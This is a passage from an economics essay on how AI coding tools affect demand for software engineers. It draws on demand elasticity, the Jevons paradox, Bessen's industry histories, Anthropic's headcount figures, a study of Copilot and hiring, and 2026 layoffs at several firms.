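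Even if the figure is right, it is an average over work that firms have already moved, presumably starting with the easiest. It is therefore a poor guide to the cost of replacing the next freelancer, let alone an employed engineer. The marketplaces sell writing, design and marketing as well as programming, mostly as separate tasks that the buyer can describe in advance.

tianpan.co argues that AI can replace engineers in work with similar features, such as moving a program to a new system or extending its tests, where the task is clear, existing tests can check the result and many agents can work at once. It can't replace them in deciding what to build or in taking responsibility for the outcome. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) examined the same distinction with an experiment. Its researchers described either a complex or a simple task to firms at random, then asked how likely they were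 to use AI for such tasks instead of hiring another entry-level employee. As the paper's full title indicates, complexity reduced the risk of automation. So σp probably differs a great deal from one kind of engineering work to another, and an estimate from freelancers is likely to be too high for a company's permanent staff.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an extreme case of a company that has handed its coding to AI. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports, citing documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. If that share measured the work that engineers no longer do, the company would need about a tenth as many of them.

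The company has instead grown from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The best source on how many are engineers is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's own researchers that used its employment records and data on how its staff use AI. Technical staff fell from 61 to 56 percent of the total because sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, according to the study as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). If those shares apply to the two headcounts, the technical staff grew roughly fivefold, from about 570 to about 3,000. That group includes researchers, so the number of software engineers is smaller.

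AI changed which people the company hired. Junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff. On the estimates above, the number of junior technical staff still rose from about 120 to about 415. In an April 2026 survey, roughly one in three managers in machine learning, and one in five in software, reported that AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

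This growth doesn't show that η is above σp. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. When customers want that much more of a product, every feature of it is worth more (a higher c), and the company can hire rapidly even if AI is replacing engineers. The managers who said they were hiring less give a hint of this replacement, although they can only guess how many people they would have hired without AI.

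Measures of code output have risen much faster than headcount. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter. Wilmers and colleagues found that commits per engineer grew about fivefold in roughly six months. They also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The adopters added far more code, and their colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human-written code. However, the engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the more productive ones may have adopted them first.

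None of this measures the number of features that reach customers. The study warns that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact". Revenue doesn't measure it either, because revenue also depends on how good the models are and how much computing capacity the company has to sell. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein observes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In August 2026, agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour a person worked, but Hochstein notes that they spent more time waiting for people than working. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI R&D work, a figure that Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) in the same month in which Claude wrote more than 90 percent of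 the code.

Anthropic's spending is also a poor guide for other companies. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on staff, a ratio of 2.8. In Tunguz's highest scenario, other companies reach the ratio of 2.3 that he attributes to Anthropic, which would mean about $515,000 per engineer at today's salaries. But a model developer uses most of its computing to train its models and run them for customers, which a bank or a retailer doesn't do.

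### When AI can do the whole job

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). In the example firm, if AI cost nothing, an A of 10 would mean 32 engineers when η is 0.5, 100 when η is 1 and 1,000 when η is 2. Elastic demand can therefore protect or create jobs even when AI does 90 percent of the work.

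Once AI can also do the last tenth of the work, the firm can buy a finished feature from either an AI or an engineer, so the elasticity of substitution between them (σp) becomes very large. Suppose a feature from AI costs $30,000. An engineer who finishes four a year without AI is then worth at most $120,000 to the firm, because it could buy the same four from AI for that amount. This limit holds even for the firm's most valuable project. A feature that brings in $500,000 is worth building either way, and the engineer saves the firm only the $30,000 it would have spent on AI. If the AI price falls to $10,000, the most she can earn from this work is $40,000.

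At a cost of $200,000, the firm employs nobody to do this work. The demand elasticity still determines how many features it ships, but AI builds all the extra ones. A long list of unbuilt features therefore gives the firm no reason to hire, though it would if every feature required engineers. The simulation described earlier, in which displacement nearly vanished at a demand elasticity of 4, is consistent with this if its σp was high but finite.

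An engineer's pay could stay above this limit if she does work that AI can't, such as taking responsibility for a payment system, because the limit applies only to the part of her job that AI can do. The limit itself could rise if computing capacity is scarce and firms bid up the price of AI.

Amodei has since become more pessimistic, and said in June 2026 that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic has written that AI may become a general substitute for human labour if its capabilities keep advancing. It cites economic models whose results range from modest growth to a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which output doubles and wages collapse. In such an economy, an engineer who lost her job to AI couldn't count on finding equally well-paid work elsewhere, because AI would limit pay there too.

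## How much more software people want when it gets cheaper

So far, the demand elasticity, η, has described one firm's list of features. A market has its own η, the percentage rise in customers' total demand for software when its price falls one percent. The market's η determines whether the industry needs more engineers, and it can be much lower than the η a single firm faces.

### The Jevons paradox

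People who expect AI to create software jobs often cite the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use, not reduce it as many of his contemporaries assumed. An engine that burns less coal for the same work makes the work cheaper, so people find many more uses for steam and burn more coal in total. This is the Jevons paradox, the case in which η is above 1. Jevons also allowed for the cost of buying and maintaining a better engine (quoted in *Quotes, data and comments*, a set of reading notes on the book). That cost offsets part of the saving, as an AI bill does.

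Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, applies Jevons's argument about coal to labour. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports that Slok expects cheaper legal, accounting and consulting work to increase the number of people in those fields. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Jevons paradox*, had already raised the same possibility for software. If code becomes cheaper, many more customers may want custom software, and an engineer's salary becomes easier to justify.

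Applying the coal argument to labour requires a second condition. More steam power meant more coal use only because the engines kept burning coal. A railway that switches to diesel can run more trains without burning any. Likewise, cheaper software creates engineering jobs only if engineers still do part of the work on each added feature. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives both conditions: demand must respond strongly to price, and technology must not easily replace people.

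In the formulas for purchased AI, the second condition is that η must exceed σp. With η at 2 and σp at 3, when the price of AI halves, the example firm ships about 60 percent more features, a Jevons paradox for software, but employs 79 engineers instead of 100.

The historical record on the second condition is reassuring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, James Bessen (2019) tracked the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. In the other cases, machines took over part of a job and people did the rest, so employment depended on demand for the product. But that record ends before AI could write and test a program, and Bessen accepts that demand stops mattering for an occupation once AI can replace it completely.

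### Cotton, steel and cars

American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. But textiles, steel and carmaking had all added jobs for decades while output per worker rose quickly, and all three spent more decades gaining jobs than losing them.

In each industry, employment growth followed an invention: the power loom, which reached American mills in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. Productivity then kept rising both while employment grew and while it fell, so productivity can't by itself explain the reversal. Bessen (2017) concludes in *Automation and Jobs* that demand had changed.

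| Industry | Yearly growth in output per hour | η at the start | η at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.9% (1820–1995) | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 2.4% (1860–1982) | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 1.4% (1910–2007) | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Cars had the slowest productivity growth of the three, but employment grew faster in carmaking than in cotton because early demand was so elastic.

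Suppose a product has 1,000 possible uses, and their values to customers are spread evenly between $0 and $100. At a price of $80, customers buy it for the 200 uses worth more than that. Cutting the price by one percent, or 80 cents, adds eight uses, so sales rise by 4 percent and η is 4. At $20, customers already buy it for 800 uses, and a one percent cut adds only two, so η is 0.25.

The price in Bessen's model covers only labour, so everything customers spend goes to wages. At a fixed wage, employment therefore rises and falls with total spending. In the example, spending is $16,000 at a price of $80, $25,000 at $50, $16,000 again at $20 and $9,000 at $10. Customers buy more of the product each time the price falls, but employment first grows by more than half, then returns to its starting level and then falls below it.

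Bessen fitted a curve of this kind to each industry's output per person, with labour productivity as the only explanatory variable. The fitted curves reproduced the rise and fall in jobs. They also help separate the effects of technology from those of foreign trade. Bessen attributes 71 percent of the 334,000 textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 to productivity that rose without a matching rise in demand. He attributes 80 percent of the 450,000 jobs lost in steel to the same cause. Technology explains only about a third of the textile losses after 1995, because clothing manufacture moved abroad and American clothing factories stopped buying cloth.

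The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anything that changed steadily, such as incomes or tastes, would fit nearly as well. When Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year as a check, he got similar predictions, with a correlation of 0.97 for cotton, 0.99 for steel and 0.75 for cars, which he found reassuring. He calls the elasticities very rough estimates, but the rise and fall in employment doesn't depend on them.

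While η is above 1, faster productivity growth adds jobs faster, as Bessen points out, but it also uses up unmet demand sooner. In the invented example, employment peaks when the price has fallen from $80 to $50, which takes a 60 percent gain in productivity. That takes 16 years if productivity grows 3 percent a year, roughly the rate in cotton, and eight years if it grows 6 percent.

### Software since 2003

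In a Boston University report published in April 2026, Bessen estimated that output per developer in the American software industry grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. The number of developers also grew, by more than 400,000 after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

He measures output in dollars, adjusted for price changes. If software sales rise by 5 percent in a year while software prices fall by 4 percent, real output has grown by about 9 percent. On this measure, software output grew by about 9.3 percent a year, much faster than output per developer, so the industry needed more people.

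Output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025. If the price elasticity of demand for software (η) had been below 1 and nothing else had changed, the number of developers would have fallen. It did not fall, which supports the view that demand is elastic.

Bessen's figures are consistent with an η of about 2.2 or about 0.8, depending on how much of the growth in output came from cheaper software. A 150 percent rise over 22 years is about 4.2 percent a year. If prices fell at that rate, and cheaper software caused all of the 9.3 percent annual growth in output, η would be about 2.2. But the same years also brought smartphones, cloud computing and online shopping, all of which made people want more software at any given price. If these accounted for 6 of the 9.3 percentage points, η would be only about 0.8, and AI would tend to reduce the number of developers.

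The deflated output is uncertain too. Software prices are hard to compare over time because the product keeps changing, and an index that misses improvements in quality understates output. Software that companies write for their own use has no price. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, point out that the US national accounts value it by what firms pay their developers. If a bank's developers build twice as much for the same pay, measured output does not rise. Bessen describes the three years of data since 2022 as only suggestive.

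### No reliable estimate of η

Nobody appears to have published a reliable direct estimate of the price elasticity of demand for software. Narayanan and Kapoor call software "highly price elastic" but offer no figure. Jim Rutt, in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, thinks total employment may rise, but asks whether demand for software is that sensitive to price.

The closest available evidence is indirect. The tail coefficient for Bing implies an η above 2, but only for one search engine and only if extra ideas are as good as existing ones. Bessen also compared computer use with job growth in 227 American industries from 1984 to 2007. Outside manufacturing, computer use was associated with employment growth about one percentage point a year faster. In manufacturing, it was associated with a loss of about 3 percent a year. He had predicted this difference because he thought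 demand for manufactured goods was closer to saturation. The comparison suggests that demand for services was still fairly elastic, but it concerns demand for what companies produced with computers, not demand for software.

Directly estimating η would require a fall in the cost of software that was unrelated to demand, and a record of what customers then bought or built. Subscription prices don't provide this evidence. A vendor that cuts its price by 10 percent learns how many more people will buy its existing product, but η concerns how many more features are worth building, and most features are never priced separately.

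### The case for large unmet demand, and the case for limits

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that software is unlike farming, where machines replaced most workers because people can eat only so much. The amount of software produced has grown about a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about 100 million lines of code. Nearly all office work benefits from software, they write, and people are using AI to make small single-purpose tools that nobody would have paid for before. Most software engineers already work for companies outside the software industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the growth to come from those companies.

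Past growth is weaker evidence than they suggest. Demand for cotton cloth also grew rapidly in the 19th century, and an observer in 1900 would have seen no sign of a limit either. In addition, η depends on the value of the next feature, and a count of lines of code is poor evidence of that value.

Their stronger argument is that consumer and business software differ. Consumer apps compete for a relatively fixed amount of attention, which fits the finding by Demirer and colleagues that total use of new apps stayed flat as their number rose sharply. Business software can grow by taking over work that people now do by hand, without taking up their free time. Demand should therefore reach its limit sooner for a games studio than for a firm that automates insurance claims.

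Rutt describes a 50-person manufacturer that has never commissioned custom software because it has nobody to specify what the software should do or to manage the project. Cheaper code doesn't remove that obstacle. Angelo writes that accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew, and the gains went to a smaller number of highly skilled accountants.

The formulas can include the customer's cost of absorbing new software. Suppose a feature costs a customer $50,000 to buy and another $100,000 in staff time to specify, introduce and learn. If engineers produce 1.5 times as much, the price falls to $33,333, but the customer's total cost falls by only 11 percent. Even if customers respond to the total cost with an η of 2, they want just 27 percent more features, and the industry needs about 16 percent fewer engineers. It would keep all its engineers only if that η were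 about 3.4. Upkeep has the same effect, since customers also pay for each feature as long as they use it.

AI may reduce these costs as well. An agent that interviews the manufacturer's staff and drafts the specification would make more software worth buying, even if code got no cheaper. How elastic demand looks over the next few years may depend more on this kind of progress than on coding speed.

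Stephan Schmidt, who coaches chief technology officers, thinks companies are short of ideas rather than developers (*Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, 2026). He offers little evidence beyond his own experience, and the long backlogs that IT managers report suggest otherwise. But a company can have a long backlog and still lack projects worth the money, because many of the ideas in it may be poor. At Microsoft, only about a third of the ideas tested did what their designers hoped.

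### Customers who build their own

In his better argument, Schmidt expects the largest wave of new software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers, who never employed developers and won't start now. He has built a newsletter tool and a program for managing his coaching clients, and only he uses them. If most of the new demand is like this, η could be very high and engineers would gain almost nothing from it.

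Some companies are also choosing to build software instead of buying it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32 percent of respondents reported that their organisation had skipped buying a software product or feature because its own staff could make an equivalent with coding agents. In a 2026 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, most of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house wrote small scripts or tools for their own team, and 18.6 percent said they were replacing a paid vendor.

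The shift doesn't show up in national spending. Software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent of US software investment between 2022 and 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent. The national accounts value in-house software by developers' pay, so they would miss extra software built by a company's existing staff and leave out the restaurant owner entirely. The McKinsey figure, by contrast, can overstate the shift, because skipping one minor purchase is enough to be counted.

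Building a rough substitute is also much easier than building a dependable one. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate 12 professional programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. Over 12 days in the autumn of 2026, it grew to 2.6 million lines of code, mostly through changes that listed an AI as co-author. The median program was 50 percent ready for real work, according to the project's own roadmaps.

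Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to keep most of the work. Enthusiasts for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL expected ordinary users to write their own programs, but that never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think the barrier was judgment and accountability, which AI doesn't supply. The argument is convincing for a payroll system but much less so for a restaurant's stock list, where the owner knows what she wants and can see when it is wrong. Engineers may keep most of the work by value while other people make most of the programs.

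When a company builds software with its own engineers instead of buying it, engineering jobs move from the vendor to the customer. The total number of jobs may even rise, because ten customers who each build a tool repeat work that one vendor used to do once.

### Why one firm faces more elastic demand than its industry

A firm that makes its product better or cheaper gains customers in two ways. Some people buy more software than before, and others switch from a rival. Only the first adds to the industry's sales.

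In a standard model of competing products, the elasticity that one firm faces is

(1 − m) × φ + m × η

Here m is the firm's share of the market, η is the elasticity for the whole market, and φ (phi) measures how readily customers switch between rivals. A firm with a tiny share faces an elasticity close to φ, while a monopolist, whose m is 1, faces η.

Suppose 20 equal companies employ 100 engineers each, φ is 4, η is 0.8, and every company passes its savings on to customers. Each company's demand elasticity is then 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 3.84. If only one company becomes 10 percent more productive, it needs about 28 more engineers. Its 19 rivals lose customers and together need about 30 fewer, so the industry employs about two fewer engineers. Once the rivals become equally productive, the first company loses its advantage and each of the 20 employs about 98 engineers, including the first,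 which had grown to about 128.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found in *Competing with Robots* that French manufacturers that adopted industrial robots expanded their employment at the expense of competitors, and that adoption reduced employment in the industry as a whole. According to MIT News, hours worked rose by 10.9 percent at the adopting firms between 2010 and 2015, while a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use went with a 3.2 percent fall in industry employment. Robots replace people in production work, so industry employment might have fallen even with fairly elastic demand. The French result is therefore good evidence that adopters take business from rivals, but weaker evidence about how coding tools will affect total employment.

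A comparison of firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't can therefore be misleading about jobs in the industry as a whole. In the example, the adopter has about 30 percent more engineers than its rivals, but the industry has lost jobs. Executives who report that AI lets them grow and hire may be right about their own companies, but all of those companies can't do so at once unless the market's η is also above 1.

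## Why firms slow hiring before they cut staff

With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and an output gain of 1.5, the example firm wants 82 engineers instead of 100. The formulas leave out the time this change takes and the cost of hiring and dismissing engineers. Some engineers leave every month anyway, so a firm that wants fewer can often reach its target just by replacing fewer of those who leave.

### The cost of hiring and dismissing

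When a firm hires an engineer, it pays recruiters, spends staff time on interviews, and then pays a full salary for months while she learns the code. These costs are an upfront investment that the firm can't recover if she leaves. Walter Oi analysed them in a 1962 paper, *Labor as a Quasi-Fixed Factor*, which Raymond and Dillon cite.

Suppose the example firm spends $60,000 (an invented figure) on recruiting and training each engineer. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, about 1.9 percent of staff left each month before AI tools arrived, which implies an average stay of a little over four years. Spread over that time, the $60,000 comes to about $14,000 a year. The firm should hire an engineer only if she will bring in at least $214,000 a year. It should keep an engineer it already employs as long as she brings in at least $200,000 a year, because it has already spent the $60,000.

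Between those two figures the firm neither hires nor dismisses anyone. If η is 1 and the 100th engineer brings in exactly $200,000, the firm keeps all 100 but doesn't replace those who leave until about 93 remain. A company that hired too many people in 2021 would do the same even if AI tools had no effect on its work, so a hiring freeze is weak evidence that AI has changed a firm's needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor list severance pay, damage to morale and the risk of having to hire people back among the drawbacks of dismissals. They also argue that a firm that dismisses experienced staff loses the unwritten knowledge that lets people use AI well. This loss is especially serious when review is the bottleneck, because people who already know the code do most of the reviewing.

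### Letting people leave

If the example firm stops hiring and 1.9 percent of its engineers leave each month, it shrinks from 100 to 82 in about ten months. Employing more people than it wants during that time costs it about $195,000. Dismissing 18 people on the first day would save that amount, which is less than $11,000 per person, or about three weeks of an engineer's cost. If severance and the other costs of a dismissal come to more than that, the firm does better to wait.

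The measured output gains imply an even smaller reduction in headcount. With the output multiplier of 1.14 from Chen and Stratton's revised estimates and an η of 0.5, the best headcount is 94, which the firm reaches after three or four months without hiring.

Waiting works less well when the gap is large. If review sped up as much as coding and A reached 4.4, the firm would want 48 engineers at the same η, and turnover alone would take more than three years to get there. Layoffs would then save far more. Raymond and Dillon note that fewer outside openings can also reduce moves between jobs. At half the usual turnover, the firm would need 21 months to reach 82 engineers. The firm also cannot choose who leaves, so it may lose people it wanted to keep.

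Uncertainty is another reason to wait, because a hiring freeze is much easier to reverse than layoffs. Suppose the firm knows that A is 1.5 but not whether η is 0.5, in which case it should have 82 engineers, or 1.5, in which case it should have 122. Keeping 100 engineers for a year costs it about $0.7 million in the first case and $0.3 million in the second. If it dismisses 18 people and η turns out to be 1.5, it has to recruit 40, at a cost of $2.4 million plus the severance.

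Expectations about future tools affect hiring and dismissals differently. If managers think that next year's AI will do a new recruit's work, the firm has to recover the $60,000 in a single year, so she must bring in $260,000 to be worth hiring. That is a good reason not to hire her, even if today's tools have changed nothing. But the firm can keep an engineer who is worth her salary today and dismiss her next year if the tools turn out as well as it hopes.

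### Contract dates as a natural experiment

This behavior is hard to test for because firms that buy AI tools early differ from the rest. In Raymond and Dillon's data, early adopters were larger, employed a higher share of technical staff and had been hiring faster before the tools existed. Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates of GitHub's contract reviews, which led some firms to adopt sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

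Many large companies store their code on GitHub's enterprise service and review the contract about once a year, when they adjust the number of licences and consider new products. The review brings together the legal, security and finance staff who have to approve a new tool, whom the firm would otherwise have to assemble separately. GitHub launched its Copilot assistant for companies in January 2023, so a firm with a review in February could consider it with little extra effort months before a firm with a review in November could. GitHub had recorded the review dates by December 2022, so firms didn't choose them with the launch in mind.

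Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 companies headquartered in the Americas or Europe. These companies employed 45 million people, including 38 percent of American programmers. GitHub's records showed which companies had bought Copilot and when. Revelio Labs, which compiles work histories mainly from LinkedIn profiles, supplied monthly figures for staff, hires and departures between January 2021 and June 2025. "Technical" staff here means software engineers and seven related groups, such as data and security engineers.

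The reviews sped up adoption. In each month before their review, about 4 percent of firms without Copilot bought it. That rate did not rise as the review approached, but it jumped in the month of the review. A year after their reviews, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than if they had still been waiting. Raymond and Dillon then compared employment at firms that had reached their review with employment at firms that hadn't.

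| Technical staff, twelve months after the review | Estimated difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hires per month | 7.6% lower | 14% lower to 0.5% lower |
| Departures per month | 2.9% higher | 5% lower to 12% higher |
| Headcount | 1.6% lower | 5% lower to 2% higher |

Hiring fell, while any change in departures or headcount was too small to detect. Job advertisements for technical staff also fell by about 14 percent, though that estimate is less certain. The time the advertisements stayed open didn't change detectably, which suggests that firms were opening fewer positions rather than struggling to fill them.

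The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample employed 823 technical staff and hired 17.7 a month, about 2% of that total, so a clear fall in hiring barely changes headcount.

- A 7.6 percent fall is 17.7 × 0.076, or about 1.35 fewer hires a month.
- Over twelve months that makes about 16 fewer hires.
- Sixteen people are about 2 percent of 823.

This is close to the estimated 1.6 percent fall in headcount, and too small to distinguish from zero in the study. If the shortfall lasted about two years, the gap would reach roughly 3.5 percent, about large enough to detect.

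The calculation applies the full 7.6 percent to every month, but hiring began to fall only about five months after the review. Adding up the monthly estimates gives about seven fewer hires in the first year, or a little under 1 percent of technical staff. Only the estimates for months eleven and twelve are statistically significant on their own.

Raymond and Dillon checked several other explanations. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no similar effect, which suggests that companies weren't simply resetting their hiring budgets at review time. Accountant hiring didn't fall, which is evidence against a general hiring freeze. The firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had signed up their biggest customers early in the year, but allowing for different trends by firm size and industry changed the results very little.

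### What adopting Copilot did to hiring

The 7.6 percent describes firms that reached a review, whether or not they bought Copilot. Most of them would have made the same decision at that point without the review. To estimate the effect of Copilot itself, Raymond and Dillon divide the change in hiring by the change in adoption. In quarterly figures, hiring fell by 0.073 on a logarithmic scale and adoption rose by 0.215, so the effect is

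0.073 / 0.215 = 0.340

which is a fall of about 29 percent, from roughly 55 technical hires a quarter to 39. It applies to firms that adopted because the review made it easier. The method assumes that a review affects hiring only through Copilot, which the accountant and pre-launch checks support but can't prove.

The estimated 29 percent fall in hiring is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval running from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The evidence that hiring fell is stronger than the evidence for the size of the fall.

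The 29 percent is surprisingly large. A firm that hired 29 percent fewer technical staff for a full year would end the year about 7.5 percent smaller. Even with an A of 1.14, which Chen and Stratton estimated for the more capable agents that came later, the formula for L gives a fall of that size only if η is about 0.4. Demand for features may be that inelastic at large, established firms. Managers may also have cut hiring because they expected more from AI than it had yet delivered, and Raymond and Dillon can't separate the two explanations.

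Copilot explains only part of the hiring slump of those years. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before the enterprise launch, as American interest rates rose. Between 2022 and 2024 it fell by 29 percent across the sample, which is the same as the Copilot estimate only by coincidence. Raymond and Dillon attribute 19 percent of that decline to Copilot if it affected only firms that adopted it because of the reviews, and 51 percent if it affected every adopter equally. They say the rest may be due to higher interest rates, firms correcting for over-hiring during the pandemic, and changes in the tax treatment of software research.

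The study's ties to Microsoft are another reason for caution. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, Raymond acknowledges support from a Microsoft Research fellowship, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot and supplied the adoption records. It isn't obvious which result Microsoft would prefer, since a tool that reduces hiring might appeal to finance directors but worry the developers who use it. The employment data came from a separate company.

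The firms are also large and old, averaging about 8,300 employees and 47 years of age. Raymond and Dillon suggest that smaller or younger companies might respond to cheaper software by expanding and hiring more.

Most importantly, the data end in June 2025. Until then Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions, and the enterprise versions of Claude Code and Cursor came out later that year, so the study predates most use of coding agents at these firms. Agents might replace more of the work, including work that experienced engineers do. Chen and Stratton, whose records cover agents, detected no effect on employment, but their estimates do not rule out a slowdown in hiring like the one Raymond and Dillon measured.

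### Fewer juniors, more selective hiring

Hiring fell mostly among junior engineers. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting Copilot on quarterly hires, again for firms that the review prompted to adopt it.

| Group | Estimated effect on hires | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | 29% fall | 61% fall to 9% rise |
| Junior software engineers | 40% fall | 72% fall to 1% rise |
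| Experienced software engineers | 15% fall | 56% fall to 64% rise |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | 24% rise | 22% fall to 122% rise |

The interval for junior software engineers barely includes zero, but the intervals for the other groups are too wide to show whether junior and experienced staff differ. A test that pools all eight technical roles gives better evidence. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate the share of coding in each role from LinkedIn job descriptions. The share ranged from 47 percent for software engineers to 5 percent for design engineers, who mostly design hardware and other products. Junior hiring fell in the four roles with the most coding and rose in the other four, although the individual estimates are noisy. Experienced hiring showed no such pattern. The gap between junior and experienced hiring widened with the share of coding in a role, and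 that result is statistically significant.

Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires at these firms started in the four coding-heavy roles. The estimates imply that adoption cuts that share to 52 percent.

Firms hired about as many experienced software engineers as before but became choosier. After a review, the average new hire in this group had 1.3 more years of potential experience, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. External appointments fell by about 13 percent, while internal appointments did not fall. The qualifications of the juniors firms still hired did not change detectably. Raymond and Dillon found no evidence that hiring shifted to India, where many of these firms employ engineers.

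Firms may not want more junior engineers, even though novices gain the most from AI on individual tasks in experiments, because a junior's work also takes up a senior engineer's time. Suppose a senior engineer costs $150 an hour and a junior $70. The senior could do a certain task alone in ten hours, for $1,500. If she delegates it, she spends four hours explaining and checking the work and the junior spends twelve hours doing it. That costs $1,440, so she delegates.

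An AI tool then halves the junior's time and cuts the senior's by 40 percent, so each can do the task in six hours. Delegating now costs $1,020, because the explaining and checking still take four hours, while the senior can do the task alone for $900. The firm has less reason to employ the junior, even though the tool has helped him more.

Raymond and Dillon suggest this kind of reallocation as one explanation. Another is that junior jobs consist largely of separate coding tasks that a manager can specify and check, and AI does this kind of work best. Experienced engineers also design systems, make judgment calls and coordinate with other teams. AI may help them write code faster but also give them more code to review, so demand for them could stay about the same. Because the data don't show who did which tasks, Raymond and Dillon can't determine which explanation matters most.

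The invented example leaves out what the junior learns from delegated work. A firm that hires few juniors may run short of senior engineers several years later, as Raymond and Dillon warn. But a trained engineer can move to a competitor, so each firm has less reason to pay for training than the industry as a whole. Juniors whom these firms turn away may find work at smaller companies or in other technical roles, so young people's employment may fall less than hiring at these firms does.

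### Companies that cut staff and mentioned AI

Large layoffs have attracted more attention than the slowdown in hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor examine three from 2026.

In February, Block, the company behind Cash App and Square, announced it would lay off 4,000 employees, about 40 percent of its staff. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI made it possible to work in "smaller and flatter teams", and pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025. If Block cut its engineers in the same proportion, A would have to be 2.8 in the formula for L when η is 0.5. Even if the company wanted no extra features, A would have to be 1.67, far above the 1.14 at the average firm in Chen and Stratton's study.

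Block had other reasons to cut staff. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone but that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity". She left, turning down a 75 percent raise to stay. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the technology executive Aaron Levie, who thinks chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype with it and don't see the work needed to finish the product.

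In April, Snap, which makes Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said AI generated 65 percent of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been pressing Snap to cut costs. The company has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and its share price had fallen by more than 30 percent in 2026. The cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in its augmented-reality division. If AI had been the cause, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the cuts to fall on programmers and similar staff across the company.

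In May, Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, announced about 3,000 job cuts alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists connected the two, but the chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI". He said the company was removing layers of management and jobs that were mostly coordination.

Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in every story of AI-driven software layoffs that they checked, and conclude that companies use AI as a respectable excuse. However, they were arguing that AI won't replace software engineers, and some of their evidence about Block comes from employees who had reason to be angry. AI and overstaffing can also both be causes. A company that already has too many engineers has more reason to cut when AI reduces the number it needs, so a chief executive who then names only AI is giving an incomplete explanation.

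### Companies that hold steady or hire

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has frozen engineering hiring instead of cutting staff. According to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026), its chief executive, Marc Benioff, credits AI with a 30 percent rise in productivity. The company also used Claude Code to finish in 13 days a migration that would otherwise have taken 231. That is about 18 times as fast, far more than the 30 percent overall gain Benioff reports, so the speedup on one project is a poor guide to A.

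If Salesforce keeps its headcount constant, it is acting as though η were about 1. At the turnover rate in Raymond and Dillon's sample, it would still have to hire the equivalent of about a fifth of its engineers each year to replace those who leave. If it stopped hiring, its engineering staff would shrink by about that much in a year without layoffs.

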